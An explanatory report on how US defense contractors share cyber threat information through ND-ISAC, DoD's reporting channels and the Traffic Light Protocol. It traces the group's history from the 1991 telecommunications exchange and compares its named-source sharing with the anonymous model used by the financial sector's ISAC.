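# The National Defense ISAC: how defense contractors share cyber threat information with each other, and what AI developers could learn from it

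## Background: why defense contractors share threat information, and through which channels

The National Defense Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ND-ISAC) is a private, member-funded organization through which US defense contractors tell each other about attacks on their computer networks. Some members compete for the same contracts, but they share information because they face many of the same attackers. A company that has just found an intruder often knows something that would help another keep the same intruder out.

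Together these companies form most of the defense industrial base (DIB). The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, defines the DIB by regulation. The current definition, in the eCFR's *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015), covers the worldwide industrial complex, including government facilities, that can research, design, produce and maintain military weapon systems and their parts. It includes both aircraft manufacturers with large security departments and machine shops with no security staff. The Department of Defense (2023) estimated that as many as 80,000 contractors might be subject to its cyber incident reporting rule. It added that the smaller ones have less to spend on security and may give adversaries a way in.

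An attacker who wants the design of a missile can target the firm that assembles it, the firm that makes its guidance unit, or a supplier further down the chain. Groups working for foreign states, which security staff call advanced persistent threats (APTs), have the patience to try all of them. They also tend to reuse their tools and servers across targets, since building new ones takes time and money. Each contractor sees only what reaches its own network, so nobody in industry sees the whole campaign unless the targets share what they have seen.

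Much of the threat information that defense contractors compare is technical, such as indicators of compromise. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (Sedenberg and Dempsey, 2018) defines an indicator of compromise as an artifact that relates to a particular security incident or attack. It may be a file name, an internet address or a hash, which is a short string computed from a file's contents and used to identify the file.

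In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a jet engine manufacturer discovers that an employee opened an attachment disguised as a conference program, which then tried to contact an unfamiliar server. She sends the file's hash and the server's address to her counterparts at a radar manufacturer, who add both to their blocking rules that afternoon. Two days later, the radar company receives the same file under another name. Its mail filter blocks the file because renaming it does not change its hash. The radar company can also search its old logs for the server's address, and may find that one of its machines contacted the server a month earlier.

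Indicators quickly become outdated. An attacker who suspects discovery can alter the file or rent another server within hours, so a warning that takes a week to arrive may be of little use. Sedenberg and Dempsey, who interviewed 16 practitioners and experts, are wary of information sharing because, they argue, the US government spent years treating it as a solution in itself and gave too little attention to trust, incentives and the quality of what people shared.

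### ISACs and ISAOs

The federal government began to press industry to share threat information in 1998, when President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63. The directive authorized the FBI to set up a national center for threat information and told a White House coordinator to encourage a private counterpart, an "information sharing and analysis center", or ISAC. The ISAC would collect reports from companies, pass information to the government and relay the government's information back. As Sedenberg and Dempsey recount, the directive foresaw one center for the whole private sector. Industries instead formed their own, on the assumption that companies in the same line of business have the most to tell each other about threats. The financial sector launched its ISAC in 1999, and by 2018 there were more than 20.

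The Homeland Security Act of 2002 later established a broader category, the information sharing and analysis organization (ISAO). It defines an ISAO as "any formal or informal entity or collaboration" that public or private organizations create to gather and analyze information about the security of critical infrastructure, and to share it voluntarily. Even a few security managers with a mailing list could qualify. Every ISAC is an ISAO, but most groups that fit the definition are not ISACs. In 2015 President Obama encouraged the creation of more ISAOs for companies that don't fit a traditional industry, and some have since formed around a region or a single problem.

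An ISAC has special standing because it is recognized as the operational body for its sector. ND-ISAC's own published history lists recognition from the defense industry's coordinating council, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the National Council of ISACs. Before that recognition, contractors had already been sharing threat information for years through the Defense Security Information Exchange (DSIE), a group they chartered in 2008 that is now the core community inside ND-ISAC.

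### Three places to take the news

When a contractor finds an intruder on its network, its contract may require it to tell DoD. It can also tell DoD voluntarily or tell its peers, and it may use all three channels for the same incident.

| | Mandatory report to DoD | DoD's voluntary DIB Cybersecurity Program | ND-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | DoD, through its Cyber Crime Center | DoD, through the same center | A private non-profit |
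| Who pays | The contractor for its own reporting, DoD for the receiving system | DoD, apart from the contractor's staff time and a digital certificate | Member companies |
| Who receives the information | DoD, which may release it to other agencies and, without names, to contractors | DoD and the other participants, normally without the source's name | Other members, often with the source's name |
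| Optional? | No, where the contract contains the clause | Yes | Yes |

The obligation comes from DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in most DoD contracts. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), the text of the clause, gives a contractor 72 hours from discovery to report a cyber incident. The duty applies when the incident affects the unclassified systems that hold "covered defense information", the information itself, or the contractor's ability to provide support that DoD has designated as operationally critical. Covered defense information is unclassified material that still needs protection, such as engineering drawings with a military use. The contractor must also look for evidence of what the intruder reached, send the Cyber Crime Center any malicious software it isolates, and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case DoD wants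 them. It must include the same duties in the relevant subcontracts.

Reports go to an office of the Cyber Crime Center (DC3) called the DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment, or DCISE. DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview* lists 21 items for a report. Most concern the company, its contracts, the officials responsible and the weapons programs involved. One line covers the attacker's technique, and indicators of compromise are mentioned as one example of what to put in the narrative.

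That balance makes sense for a customer trying to find out what it has lost. DCISE's director, Terry Kalka, told Host (2026), in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*, that senior officials may have to change how they buy a system or run a mission if sensitive information has leaked, and that they need to know when ransomware stops a munitions supplier from delivering. The same report is also used to warn other contractors. DoD may release it for any lawful government purpose, including law enforcement, though it must try to limit identifying details to what that purpose requires. Companies have reasons to be careful about what they share this way.

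The number of contractors that report in practice is hard to establish. The Department of Defense's *Information Collection Requirements; Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS); Cyber Incident Reporting* (2026) puts the number of respondents at 1,971, but that figure also covers paperwork on cloud services and on exceptions to security standards.

The 72-hour rule has survived a year of changes to federal purchasing rules. In July 2026 DoD suspended the next phase of its program for certifying contractors' security, but the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) keeps the clause's baseline security requirements in force. Contractors for most other federal agencies may soon face a similar deadline. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) reports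 that an earlier draft of the rules for those contractors allowed only eight hours. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, still objects to 72 hours and has asked for 30 days.

### The voluntary government program

The mandatory rule doesn't cover much of the useful evidence. DC3 invites voluntary reports of phishing emails, vulnerability scanning, suspected APT activity and break-ins that did not affect DoD information. The radar company's blocked email in the example above would fall into this voluntary category. The DIB Cybersecurity Program exists for this kind of sharing, and DCISE runs the program's daily exchange of information.

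DoD opened the program in 2012 to contractors that held security clearances and could store classified material, about 2,650 companies at the time. By 2022, 45% of applicants were ineligible. DoD therefore opened the program to every contractor that owns or operates an unclassified system handling covered defense information (Department of Defense, 2024). Under the regulation as of June 2026, these contractors need only sign the Framework Agreement, a standard contract with the government. They still need a Secret-level facility clearance to receive classified threat data electronically.

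Sources conflict on whether applicants still need a "medium assurance certificate", a digital credential for secure communication with DoD. Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Expands Contractor Cybersecurity Information Sharing Program* (2024) described the rule change as replacing the certificate requirement with registration on a procurement website. But in its 2026 press release inviting new partners, DC3 still tells applicants that they should have the certificate, and Kalka told Host that it costs a few hundred dollars. A company applying now will probably have to buy one, though there is no membership fee.

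Participants received 1,260 threat products and 131,000 indicators in fiscal year 2025, according to Kalka's 2026 slide presentation, *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*. Kalka also states that 95% of DCISE's threat data is not commercially available. That is the office's own figure, and it doesn't measure how quickly the data arrives. In 2018, Sedenberg and Dempsey judged that much of what the federal government shared with companies was out of date or otherwise of no practical use. Their study covered many agencies and came before DCISE's recent growth, so it can't establish how well DCISE performs today.

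Membership has grown more slowly than the Department of Defense expected. In 2023, when the program had roughly 1,000 participants, the department forecast about 800 new ones a year once it relaxed the rules, and eventually 8,000. In May 2026, two years after the rules changed, Kalka put membership at 1,300, under 2% of the 80,000 contractors that the reporting clause might cover. A pause in admissions, which had ended by then, may explain part of the shortfall.

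Two of the program's rules matter for the comparison with ND-ISAC. First, DCISE removes the reporting company's name before passing the information to other contractors, unless the company waives that protection. Kalka credits this anonymity with building trust. Second, under the regulation in the eCFR, participants may share information from the government only inside their own company, with US citizens who need to know it, unless DoD authorizes more. A contractor that learns of a malicious server from DCISE therefore cannot forward the warning to its peers in a private group without that authorization. The restriction does not cover what the contractor discovers on its own network.

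Those discoveries are well suited to the private channel, ND-ISAC. It is a non-profit outside the government, and no contract clause obliges a company to join it or share information with it. By ND-ISAC's own account, much of the information shared in its DSIE community names the company that supplied it, on the understanding that recipients will not pass the name on. An analyst at the radar company would know that the warning came from the engine builder, and could call to ask how the attachment behaved.

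### The Traffic Light Protocol

Whichever channel a company uses, it needs a quick way to tell recipients how far they may pass a warning on. Security teams have used the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) for this for about two decades. The current version, 2.0, dates from August 2022 and comes from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* gives these definitions:

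| Label | How far a recipient may pass the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | No further; it is for the individual recipients only |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Within the recipient's organization, to people who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Within the organization and to its clients, to people who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Within the wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | To anyone |

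Older documents use TLP:WHITE for what is now CLEAR. AMBER+STRICT is new in version 2.0 and addresses a practical problem with plain AMBER, which lets recipients share information with their clients. Clients are those who receive cybersecurity services from an organization, and a large contractor's clients can include its subsidiaries. If the engine builder labels its warning AMBER, the radar company can pass it to a subsidiary whose network it protects. Under AMBER+STRICT, the radar company would need the engine builder's permission first, but it could still use the indicators to defend the subsidiary without sharing them.

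According to the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an ISAC's managers may distribute an AMBER message to the members if the sender addressed it to the ISAC. An ordinary member that receives an AMBER message may not forward it to fellow members on its own initiative. A GREEN message can spread further than its sender intends, because "community" means the entire cybersecurity profession unless the sender defines it more narrowly. A contractor that wants a GREEN warning to stay within the defense industry has to state that limit in writing.

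TLP labels govern how widely information may be shared, but they do not cover whether the name of the company that supplied it may be shared too, so a group that wants to protect its sources needs a separate rule. TLP also has no legal force of its own, so ISACs generally bind members to the labels through terms of service or other contracts, as Sedenberg and Dempsey found.

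## How the contractors' group was founded and grew into a sector-wide center

Defense contractors modeled their group on the Network Security Information Exchange (NSIE), a telecommunications group in which competing companies discussed break-ins with each other. Several contractors already belonged to it. Their own group began as an informal offshoot, then became a trade association's working group in 2008, an independent corporation in 2015 and the core of a center for the whole defense industry in 2017.

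### The telecommunications group of 1991

The NSIE grew out of a question from the White House. In April 1990, according to the National Communications System's *Guide to Understanding the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications* (2001), the chair of a National Security Council committee asked what government and industry should do to protect critical telecommunications from hackers. The manager of the National Communications System, the federal office that planned emergency communications, turned to the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), through which companies advise the president. An NSTAC task force then looked for a way to exchange security information.

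The result was two groups, one for government agencies and one for companies. Each finalized its charter in May 1991, and the two first met jointly in June and continued to do so about every two months. The company representatives were mostly specialists who prevented or investigated intrusions. They talked about break-ins to the software and databases that run telephone networks, new hacking tools, weaknesses an intruder might use, and current criminal cases.

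Every member organization, including government agencies, had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, still had not signed in 2001, so it could not take part. The Department of Energy asked to join in 1997 but never signed.

The original charters also included a role for the NSIE in responding to attacks as they happened. The company group recommended dropping this role because it implied that the NSIE had some authority over how members restored their networks. Members dealt with their own networks first and told the others afterward, usually at the next meeting, or by phone or email if something couldn't wait. During the Melissa and I Love You virus outbreaks, government officials contacted the company representatives to confirm what was happening and discuss countermeasures.

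NSTAC at first limited the company group to ten members so that they could learn to trust each other. In 1995 it admitted Boeing and Bank of America to test how growth would affect the group. The meetings continued to work, and in 1997 NSTAC opened the group to any NSTAC company that wanted to join. Eleven more joined, although some never named a representative. The March 2001 membership list has 19 companies, including four large defense contractors: Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and SAIC.

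ND-ISAC's own accounts of this early period are unreliable. Its longest history dates the formation of the NSIE to after the presidential directive of 1998, and its page on the 2017 transition calls the NSIE the "National Security Information Exchange". CISA's fact sheet *Network Security Information Exchange* and the National Communications System both give the year as 1991 and the first word of the name as "Network". CISA also lists similar exchanges in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, so the defense contractors were not the only ones to copy the model.

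### From informal contacts to a charter

In the early 2000s, the NSIE's defense industry members began holding discussions among themselves. According to ND-ISAC, they discussed threats and how to meet DoD's security requirements, which would have mattered little to companies outside the industry, such as Bank of America. After several years of these discussions, they created DSIE.

The organization has given several dates for its beginning. Carlos Kizzee, then DSIE's executive director, wrote that it was established on February 19, 2008, in slides for the ISAO Standards Organization's *Online Public Forum* (2017). DSIE's press release *Defense Security Exchange Celebrates Milestone* (2017), issued six weeks after the slides, celebrated a decade of work since 2007. Other pages give earlier dates.

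| Date | What happened | Where the date appears |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Defense companies in the NSIE began to collaborate informally | ND-ISAC's longest history |
| 2005 | They formed an ad hoc subset of the NSIE | ND-ISAC's page on the 2017 transition |
| 2006 | They had the "initial vision" of a defense industry group | Kizzee's slides for the ISAO Standards Organization; ND-ISAC's longest history also dates its "legacy" to this year |
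| 2007 | They adopted the name DSIE | DSIE's 2017 press release |
| February 19, 2008 | Five companies established DSIE | Kizzee's slides for the ISAO Standards Organization |

Most of these dates can be right because they mark different steps. The safest summary is that the companies named the group in 2007 and chartered it in 2008. The one remaining conflict is over when DSIE joined the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), the trade association that became its parent. The date is 2007 on the transition page and early 2008 in the press release.

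Because DSIE became an NDIA working group, the companies presumably didn't have to set up a corporation for something that was still an experiment. In 2008 DSIE also took on a public role as the cyber sub-council of the Defense Industrial Base Sector Coordinating Council (DIB SCC), the industry council that speaks to government on security policy.

The founders copied only part of the NSIE. They created a group for companies but no matching government group for it to meet with, and DoD became an outside partner. ND-ISAC's histories don't explain the choice. One possible reason is that DoD was building its own program for sharing information with contractors. Nextgov's *Increased trust boosts Pentagon-industry info sharing* (2014) dates the pilot of that voluntary program to 2007, the year DSIE got its name.

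Speed may also have mattered. At the Department of Homeland Security's *Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations Public Meeting* (2015), Chris Folk of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the government, recalled that the government had taken too long to pass information on under early sharing arrangements, and that companies often got it faster by other routes. MITRE later belonged to DSIE, but Folk was describing government arrangements in general, as they were shortly after DSIE was founded. His remark helps explain why companies valued a private channel once they had one, but it is weaker evidence of why they started it.

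### The founders and their reasons

General Electric, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon were among the founding members, according to DSIE's *Defense Security Information Exchange Commemorates First ISAO Anniversary* (2016). Kizzee's slides put the number of founders at five but don't name them. The fifth may have been Boeing, which belonged to the NSIE and later had a seat on DSIE's board, but this is a guess.

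Of the four companies that DSIE named, only Lockheed Martin and Raytheon are on the NSIE's 2001 list. General Electric and Northrop Grumman may have joined the NSIE later. If they didn't, DSIE's founders included companies from outside the NSIE, although the standard account describes DSIE as an NSIE offshoot.

DSIE's early members were mostly major contractors "who were seeing APT [advanced persistent threats] on a daily basis", Christina Fowler of MITRE recalled in the DSIE press release. Fowler chaired DSIE's steering committee in 2017 and had been involved for nine years by then. Her account is the best evidence of what drove these companies together.

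Fowler was speaking for the group and named no particular attack. Senator Mike Rounds said at the opening of a 2019 hearing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 116-260*) that the reported breach of a Navy contractor the year before had "shocked" DoD into action, but that adversaries had been stealing designs from contractors for much longer. His statement gives Fowler's account general, independent support but does not link any intrusion to DSIE's founding. Frequent intrusions were probably why the group was founded, but the public record does not show which ones.

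### Leaving the trade association

DSIE was part of NDIA for about seven years. By 2014, according to the organization, the group's depth, value and possible scope had become too great for a trade association's committee, and its board set out to make it independent. On March 10, 2015, it incorporated in the District of Columbia under a new name, Defense Industrial Base Information Sharing and Analysis Organization (DIB-ISAO). Its tax category was 501(c)(6), the one for non-profit business associations. The group kept DSIE as its trade name. ND-ISAC describes the separation from NDIA as amicable.

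None of these accounts identifies anything that DSIE wanted to do but could not do as a committee. But a corporation can hire staff and sign contracts in its own name, and DSIE soon had both a director and a supplier. On April 2, 2015, the software company NC4 (2015) announced that it was providing DSIE's system for exchanging threat information. The Department of Homeland Security's *ISAO Workshop Agenda* (2015) lists Kizzee as DSIE's executive director that June. Either arrangement may have begun before DSIE incorporated.

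The large contractors stayed in charge. In 2017 the five board members came from L-3 Technologies, Lockheed Martin, GE Aviation, Boeing and Raytheon, and served two-year terms. Below the board, a steering committee of 15 member companies oversaw the working groups and managed the organization day to day.

The new corporate name came from a change in federal policy 25 days before the incorporation. On February 13, 2015, President Obama signed Executive Order 13691, which encouraged companies to form ISAOs. The order instructed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to promote ISAOs and to set up an organization to write voluntary standards for them.

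Ben Flatgard of the National Security Council staff explained the order's aims at the Department of Homeland Security's *Information Sharing and Analysis Organization (ISAO) Workshop* (2015). The administration wanted to make it easier for companies to trust each other and to get information moving between industries. It also wanted organizations that DHS could work with, and hoped they would make it easier to pass a law protecting companies from liability when they shared information.

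ISAOs were welcome to share information with the government but did not have to. At the Department of Homeland Security's public meeting in March 2015, Mike Darling, a department official, said that even an ISAO whose members never wanted to talk to the government would be "a win from our perspective". DSIE could therefore call itself an ISAO without changing how it worked.

DSIE later said it had incorporated in response to the president's call, and described itself as the first organization to formally define itself as an ISAO. The first claim is doubtful, because DSIE elsewhere attributed its wish for independence to the group's growth up to 2014, and 25 days is a short time to plan a corporation. The order probably influenced what DSIE called itself rather than its decision to incorporate.

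Whether DSIE was the first ISAO depends largely on what "formally" means. The legal category had existed since 2002, and eight days after DSIE incorporated, Tim Roxey of the electricity industry's ISAC told the DHS meeting that his organization was an ISAO too. The label also didn't quite fit DSIE, because the order was aimed at groups outside the traditional sectors and defense already had a sector council.

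Two errors in the organization's documents can mislead anyone checking this history. The 2016 press release gives the order's number as 13961 instead of 13691 all five times. Kizzee's slides date the incorporation to March 10, 2014. The year is almost certainly a slip for 2015, since the day and month are right and DSIE celebrated its first anniversary in March 2016 and its second in March 2017.

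### A larger organization around the old one

DSIE mainly served the "primes", the large contractors that deal directly with DoD. It had already partnered with the chemical industry's ISAC, but its leaders concluded that the defense industry and its suppliers needed to coordinate more broadly.

They put a larger organization around DSIE instead of opening DSIE itself to the suppliers. The DIB-ISAO sponsored a new non-profit, ND-ISAC, and the DIB-ISAO's members voted to merge into it. The merger took effect on September 28, 2017, and the plan was to dissolve the DIB-ISAO afterward. DSIE continued as a community inside ND-ISAC and kept its own identity.

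In ND-ISAC's *National Defense ISAC Announces Official Formation* (2017), Mark Ackerman of Boeing, who sat on DSIE's board and helped lead the change, called the arrangement "tiered sharing". Experienced security teams would keep a selective group for discussing advanced attacks. The wider organization would connect them with companies down to the smallest supplier, and those companies could also use its training and services. This protected what DSIE's members valued most, but it meant a small supplier would not automatically see what the prime contractors told each other.

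Defense Daily blurred that distinction when it reported that ND-ISAC's members would have full access to the security and data tools of DSIE's threat center. ND-ISAC's announcement had promised members tools and data in general terms, and it described DSIE as "highly-selective". ND-ISAC replaced the DIB-ISAO, while DSIE continued inside ND-ISAC, but ND-ISAC's current website confusingly lists DSIE among the organization's former names.

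The merger also widened ND-ISAC's scope from cyber threats to what emergency planners call "all hazards". It took on physical security, industrial security and insider threats, meaning harm done by a company's own staff. If a machine shop finds that a departing employee has copied the drawings for a missile part, advice from a company that has handled the same problem might help, while a list of malicious internet addresses would not.

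It is unclear how much members share on these newer subjects. ND-ISAC now highlights services such as a portal for sharing cyber threat information and "Cyber Assist" resources for suppliers, which suggests that cyber remains its main focus.

### A separate "DIB ISAC"

Another organization, the Defense Industrial Base ISAC (DIB ISAC), had almost the same name. The ISAO Standards Organization's directory lists it separately from ND-ISAC. Its entry, listed under Alabama, describes a chapter whose members worked together against cyber and physical threats and drew on the resources of a national organization.

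The DIB ISAC was therefore distinct from the DIB-ISAO, at least on paper. The DIB ISAC's directory entry lists no founding date or members and does not indicate whether it is still active. ND-ISAC's histories do not mention it. The DIB ISAC may have been a regional effort that never gained the standing of a national center, but what became of it is unknown.

### The directors

Kizzee led DSIE for about three years and served as ND-ISAC's interim director during the merger and the following year. ND-ISAC announced his successor, Steve Shirley, on December 3, 2018, in the press release *National Defense ISAC Announces New Executive Director* (2018). Inside Defense reported the appointment the same day. Kizzee stayed on to recruit members and manage partnerships.

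Shirley came from the government side of information sharing. He had been executive director of the DoD Cyber Crime Center and overseen the voluntary DIB Cybersecurity Program when 580 companies took part. Before that, he was an Air Force colonel and vice commander of its investigations office. ND-ISAC expected his experience to align it more closely with DoD. The companies kept formal control, since the executive director sits on the board without a vote.

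Shirley was appointed eight years ago and may no longer lead ND-ISAC as of December 2026. The organization's "About" page does not list a director.

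## The rules of trust: named sources inside, silence outside

Members of ND-ISAC normally tell each other which company a warning came from, and they promise not to tell anyone else. ND-ISAC's *NDISAC Overview* describes sharing inside the organization as "generally done with full attribution among the participants", with the assurance that nobody will name them outside it. An earlier brochure, also titled *NDISAC Overview* (2019), has the same wording. NDISAC's longest history claims only that "a large amount" of the sharing in DSIE names the source, so some information evidently circulates without a name.

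The company's name should never leave the group, but the information it shares sometimes can, because ND-ISAC reserves only AMBER and RED material for members. This implies that members may pass on GREEN or WHITE material as long as they don't say where it came from. But the *Overview* assures members that what they share "is not subject to further dissemination". Taken literally, this would make the GREEN label pointless, so it probably describes the default.

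### The non-disclosure agreement

Defense companies first protected this kind of information through separate agreements. Several large contractors had signed them with each other by 2006, according to *Information Sharing*, a slide presentation from about 2011 by McMahon, Lockheed Martin's chief information security officer. In 2008 DSIE introduced a single mutual agreement and a secure portal where analysts from different companies could work together, and more than 30 companies were soon using it. Each company signs a mutual agreement once, whereas 30 companies signing separately with each other would have needed 435 agreements, possibly with different terms.

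ND-ISAC's website mentions its agreement but doesn't give the terms. The nearest public equivalent is a sample agreement in ENISA's *Good Practice Guide* (2009). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, commissioned the guide for countries that wanted to set up their own versions of the NSIE, the telecommunications group that DSIE copied. The sample follows British practice and English law, so ND-ISAC's terms may differ, but any such agreement must address the same problems.

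Unless the company that supplies a report specifies otherwise, the sample classifies the report as AMBER and the company's identity as RED, which is stricter. So a recipient can give colleagues the address of a malicious server but can't tell them who found it.

Recipients may use the information only to improve the security of their own networks and the country's communications. They must return or destroy it if the source asks, and tell the source immediately if it leaks. Even the fact that members are discussing a subject is confidential. If a court or regulator compels a recipient to disclose something, the recipient must notify the source, beforehand if the law allows. The source doesn't guarantee that its information is accurate and isn't liable if someone relies on an error in it.

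Some exchanges started without a binding agreement because they feared one would make sharing harder. ENISA describes a group that used informal guidelines until a partner exchange in another country insisted on a legal agreement before giving the group fuller access to a website.

### The labels

ND-ISAC uses the TLP labels alongside the agreement. The *Overview* lists Red, Amber, Green and White, the colors used before the 2022 revision, so it is unclear whether members now use AMBER+STRICT.

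ND-ISAC restricts AMBER material to its members, whereas the standard label also lets a recipient warn its clients. FIRST's standard allows this narrower rule because a source can add restrictions, and the "organization" within which AMBER information circulates can be as large as a sharing group's whole membership.

The NSIE had its own three levels, which the National Communications System set out in 2001. They correspond roughly to today's labels:

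| NSIE level | Who could receive the information | Nearest TLP label |
|---|---|---|
| N-1 | Other NSIE representatives only | RED |
| N-2 | People in member organizations who needed it, in their own representative's judgment | AMBER+STRICT |
| N-3 | People outside the member organizations | GREEN or CLEAR |

N-1 was slightly looser than RED because representatives could brief another representative who had missed the meeting. N-3 covered both sharing with a neighboring industry and sharing with the public. The NSIE mostly used N-3 for white papers, workshops and other material meant for wide circulation.

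Most discussion at NSIE meetings took place at N-2, which limited sharing to organizations on the membership list, so a company knew in advance which organizations might receive its report. Under ordinary AMBER, that depends on who each recipient's clients are. ND-ISAC keeps AMBER information among members, which gives its sources the same certainty they would have had in the NSIE.

### The individuals

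In addition to the company's agreement, the NSIE required every representative and guest to sign a personal acknowledgment before their first meeting, and every representative to hold a SECRET clearance. ENISA found that the British exchange checked applicants' identity and employment. Exchanges of this type also don't let representatives send substitutes, because people say less when a stranger is in the room.

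The Cipher Brief's *Measuring the Web of Cyber Information Sharing* notes that trust in the defense and intelligence communities usually has to go through the security clearance process. ND-ISAC's public pages, however, mention neither a clearance requirement nor a personal signature. ND-ISAC is open to many kinds of suppliers and service companies, and requiring everyone to hold a clearance would exclude many of them. DSIE, the selective community inside ND-ISAC, may have stricter requirements.

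### What a name is worth

ND-ISAC argues that members can tell how far to trust a report as soon as they see who sent it. It goes further in its account of its history, claiming that members can act quickly, with "absolute confidence in the data validity". That is too strong, because even a good security team can mistake a harmless server for a hostile one.

A more modest version of the argument is convincing. Suppose a report lists a server that also hosts the websites of legitimate businesses, and blocking it would cut employees off from some of their suppliers. A recipient may block the server before investigating if the report comes from a company whose analysts have been right for years, but would probably investigate first if the report were anonymous.

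*Cyber-security* (Messenger, 2006), a study for the British government's infrastructure security center, drew on interviews conducted over a year with security professionals in Britain and the United States. The interviewees also thought that removing a company's name protected the company but gave the information less weight, which mattered because a recipient might have to spend a lot of money to act on it. Packt's *Threat intelligence sharing*, a chapter for practitioners, likewise warns that security teams may not use information that has no credible source attached. Both rely on professional judgment rather than measurements of how often teams ignore anonymous warnings.

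The recipient of a named report also knows whom to call with questions, which would otherwise have to go through an intermediary, if they could be asked at all. Names can also reveal what the targets have in common. If three companies report the same email campaign and all work on one missile, a fourth company on that program has good reason to expect the same emails.

McMahon lists an "intelligence echo" among the risks of sharing. The slides don't explain the term, but it presumably means that one report comes back by several routes and looks like independent confirmation. Recipients can spot this more easily if every copy carries the original source's name.

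The main drawback of naming sources is that competitors learn about a company's security failures. Messenger's interviewees could weigh good and bad outcomes together, but the bad ones "loomed large." Naming may therefore affect what companies share, since it is easier for a company to put its name to an attack it blocked than to one that succeeded. No published data show whether this happens in ND-ISAC. A leak also does more damage when the report names the company that shared it.

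### The financial sector's alternative

By contrast, the financial industry's ISAC, FS-ISAC, removes the originator's name from every alert in SHARE, its threat intelligence application, unless the originator explicitly agrees to be named. This rule is in its *Operating Rules*, in effect since 2022.

FS-ISAC, whose staff know the source of a report, makes up for some of what recipients lose by not knowing it. Its systems confirm who sent the report, extract the indicators and compare them with other data, and its analysts assess the submission. Messenger's interviewees thought that having a trusted third party pass on information in this way was a useful compromise.

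FS-ISAC names outside sources, such as government agencies, when it can. It evidently considers names useful and withholds members' names to protect them. Members can also talk to each other in a chat application, CONNECT, where the rules don't guarantee anonymity.

FS-ISAC's approach seems to be the more common one. *Building a National Cyber Information-Sharing Ecosystem* (Bakis and Wang, 2017) reports that members of many ISACs submit information anonymously, which supports ND-ISAC's description of its own model as "relatively unique". Bakis and Wang worked for MITRE, which belonged to DSIE. *Using Trust and Anonymity to Expand the Use of Anonymizing Systems* found that software designed to hide the identities of everyone involved was promising and fairly cheap but not widely adopted for sharing security information.

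The government's program for contractors also withholds names, and DC3 describes the indicators it distributes as "non-attributable". DSIE may have chosen to name sources partly because its members are a smaller group of analysts who meet at conferences and work on the same problems. A contractor reporting to DCISE is sharing information with the government, its customer, and through DCISE with more than a thousand companies, most of which it doesn't know.

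### Does the portal allow anonymity?

ND-ISAC's *Membership Benefits* says members get a portal that "enables anonymous information sharing". The *Overview* uses the same phrase a few paragraphs after its statement about full attribution. ND-ISAC doesn't explain how it reconciles anonymous sharing with full attribution.

The simplest explanation is that members usually give their names but can choose not to, which would fit the words "generally" and "a large amount". It also has a precedent in the British exchange, where a company that didn't want to be identified could tell the chair in confidence, and the chair would brief the others without naming it. The NSIE also kept a database of known vulnerabilities and removed anything that could identify who had reported them.

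The phrase may also be leftover marketing copy. ND-ISAC's "About" page describes the portal as a place for "trusted" sharing and doesn't mention anonymity, and its membership page repeats the claim of full attribution but omits the phrase. Or DSIE's members may use names while the wider organization relies more on anonymous reports.

The two statements are consistent under any of these explanations, but "full attribution" overstates the rule. It is also unclear whether ND-ISAC's staff can see who submitted an anonymous report. If they can't, nobody can check the source's track record or pass a question back to it.

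### One warning from start to finish

Suppose the engine manufacturer from the earlier example discovers that the fake conference program was part of a phishing campaign against 40 of its engineers. Its analyst writes a report with the sender's address, the file's hash, the server's address and a short account of what happened, including that one engineer opened the file. The rest of this example combines ND-ISAC's published rules with the general guidance on TLP, and uses the ENISA and FS-ISAC documents where ND-ISAC's rules are not public.

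The analyst first labels the whole report AMBER, because she doesn't want the engineer's mistake to become known outside the group. If she forgot to label it, both ENISA's sample and FS-ISAC's rules would treat it as AMBER. Speech is riskier, because CISA tells people to assume that an unlabeled remark is CLEAR, which means anyone may repeat it. Unless ND-ISAC's agreement provides otherwise, a member who describes a break-in by phone should state the label first.

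She then posts the report on the portal under her company's name. Even a closed group can include many people. In 2017, DSIE had 74 member companies and about 450 active analysts.

At the radar manufacturer, an analyst blocks the sender and the server, searches the mail archive for the hash, and calls the engine manufacturer to ask which engineers the attackers chose. He can also discuss the report with any other company that received it, since CISA allows this regardless of its label. He gives the indicators to the colleagues who run the mail system. If ND-ISAC's agreement protects a source's identity as strictly as ENISA's sample does, he leaves out the engine manufacturer's name, which they don't need in order to block an address.

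He now wants to warn a machine shop that makes antenna housings for the radar company and doesn't belong to ND-ISAC. The report is AMBER, so ND-ISAC's rule bars him from sending it to the shop. Ordinary TLP wouldn't help him much either. It would let him warn clients whose networks his company protects, but the shop is a supplier.

His safest course is to ask the engine manufacturer. CISA suggests three ways for a source to give permission: approving a single request, adding a note to the report that names the extra recipients, or signing a standing agreement that covers future reports. The engine manufacturer will probably let him pass on the indicators but not the story about its engineer.

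He may also be able to protect the shop without telling it anything, as a conglomerate may do for a subsidiary under AMBER+STRICT. If the radar company filters the shop's email, it could add the hostile address to the filter.

The case is less clear if he finds the same phishing email in his own company's archive. FS-ISAC's rules don't treat information as confidential if a member already had it or developed it "without reference to" what another member shared. The radar company already had the email, but it learned from the engine manufacturer that the email was malicious. ND-ISAC may have a rule for this, but if it doesn't, a careful analyst would ask before sharing the email.

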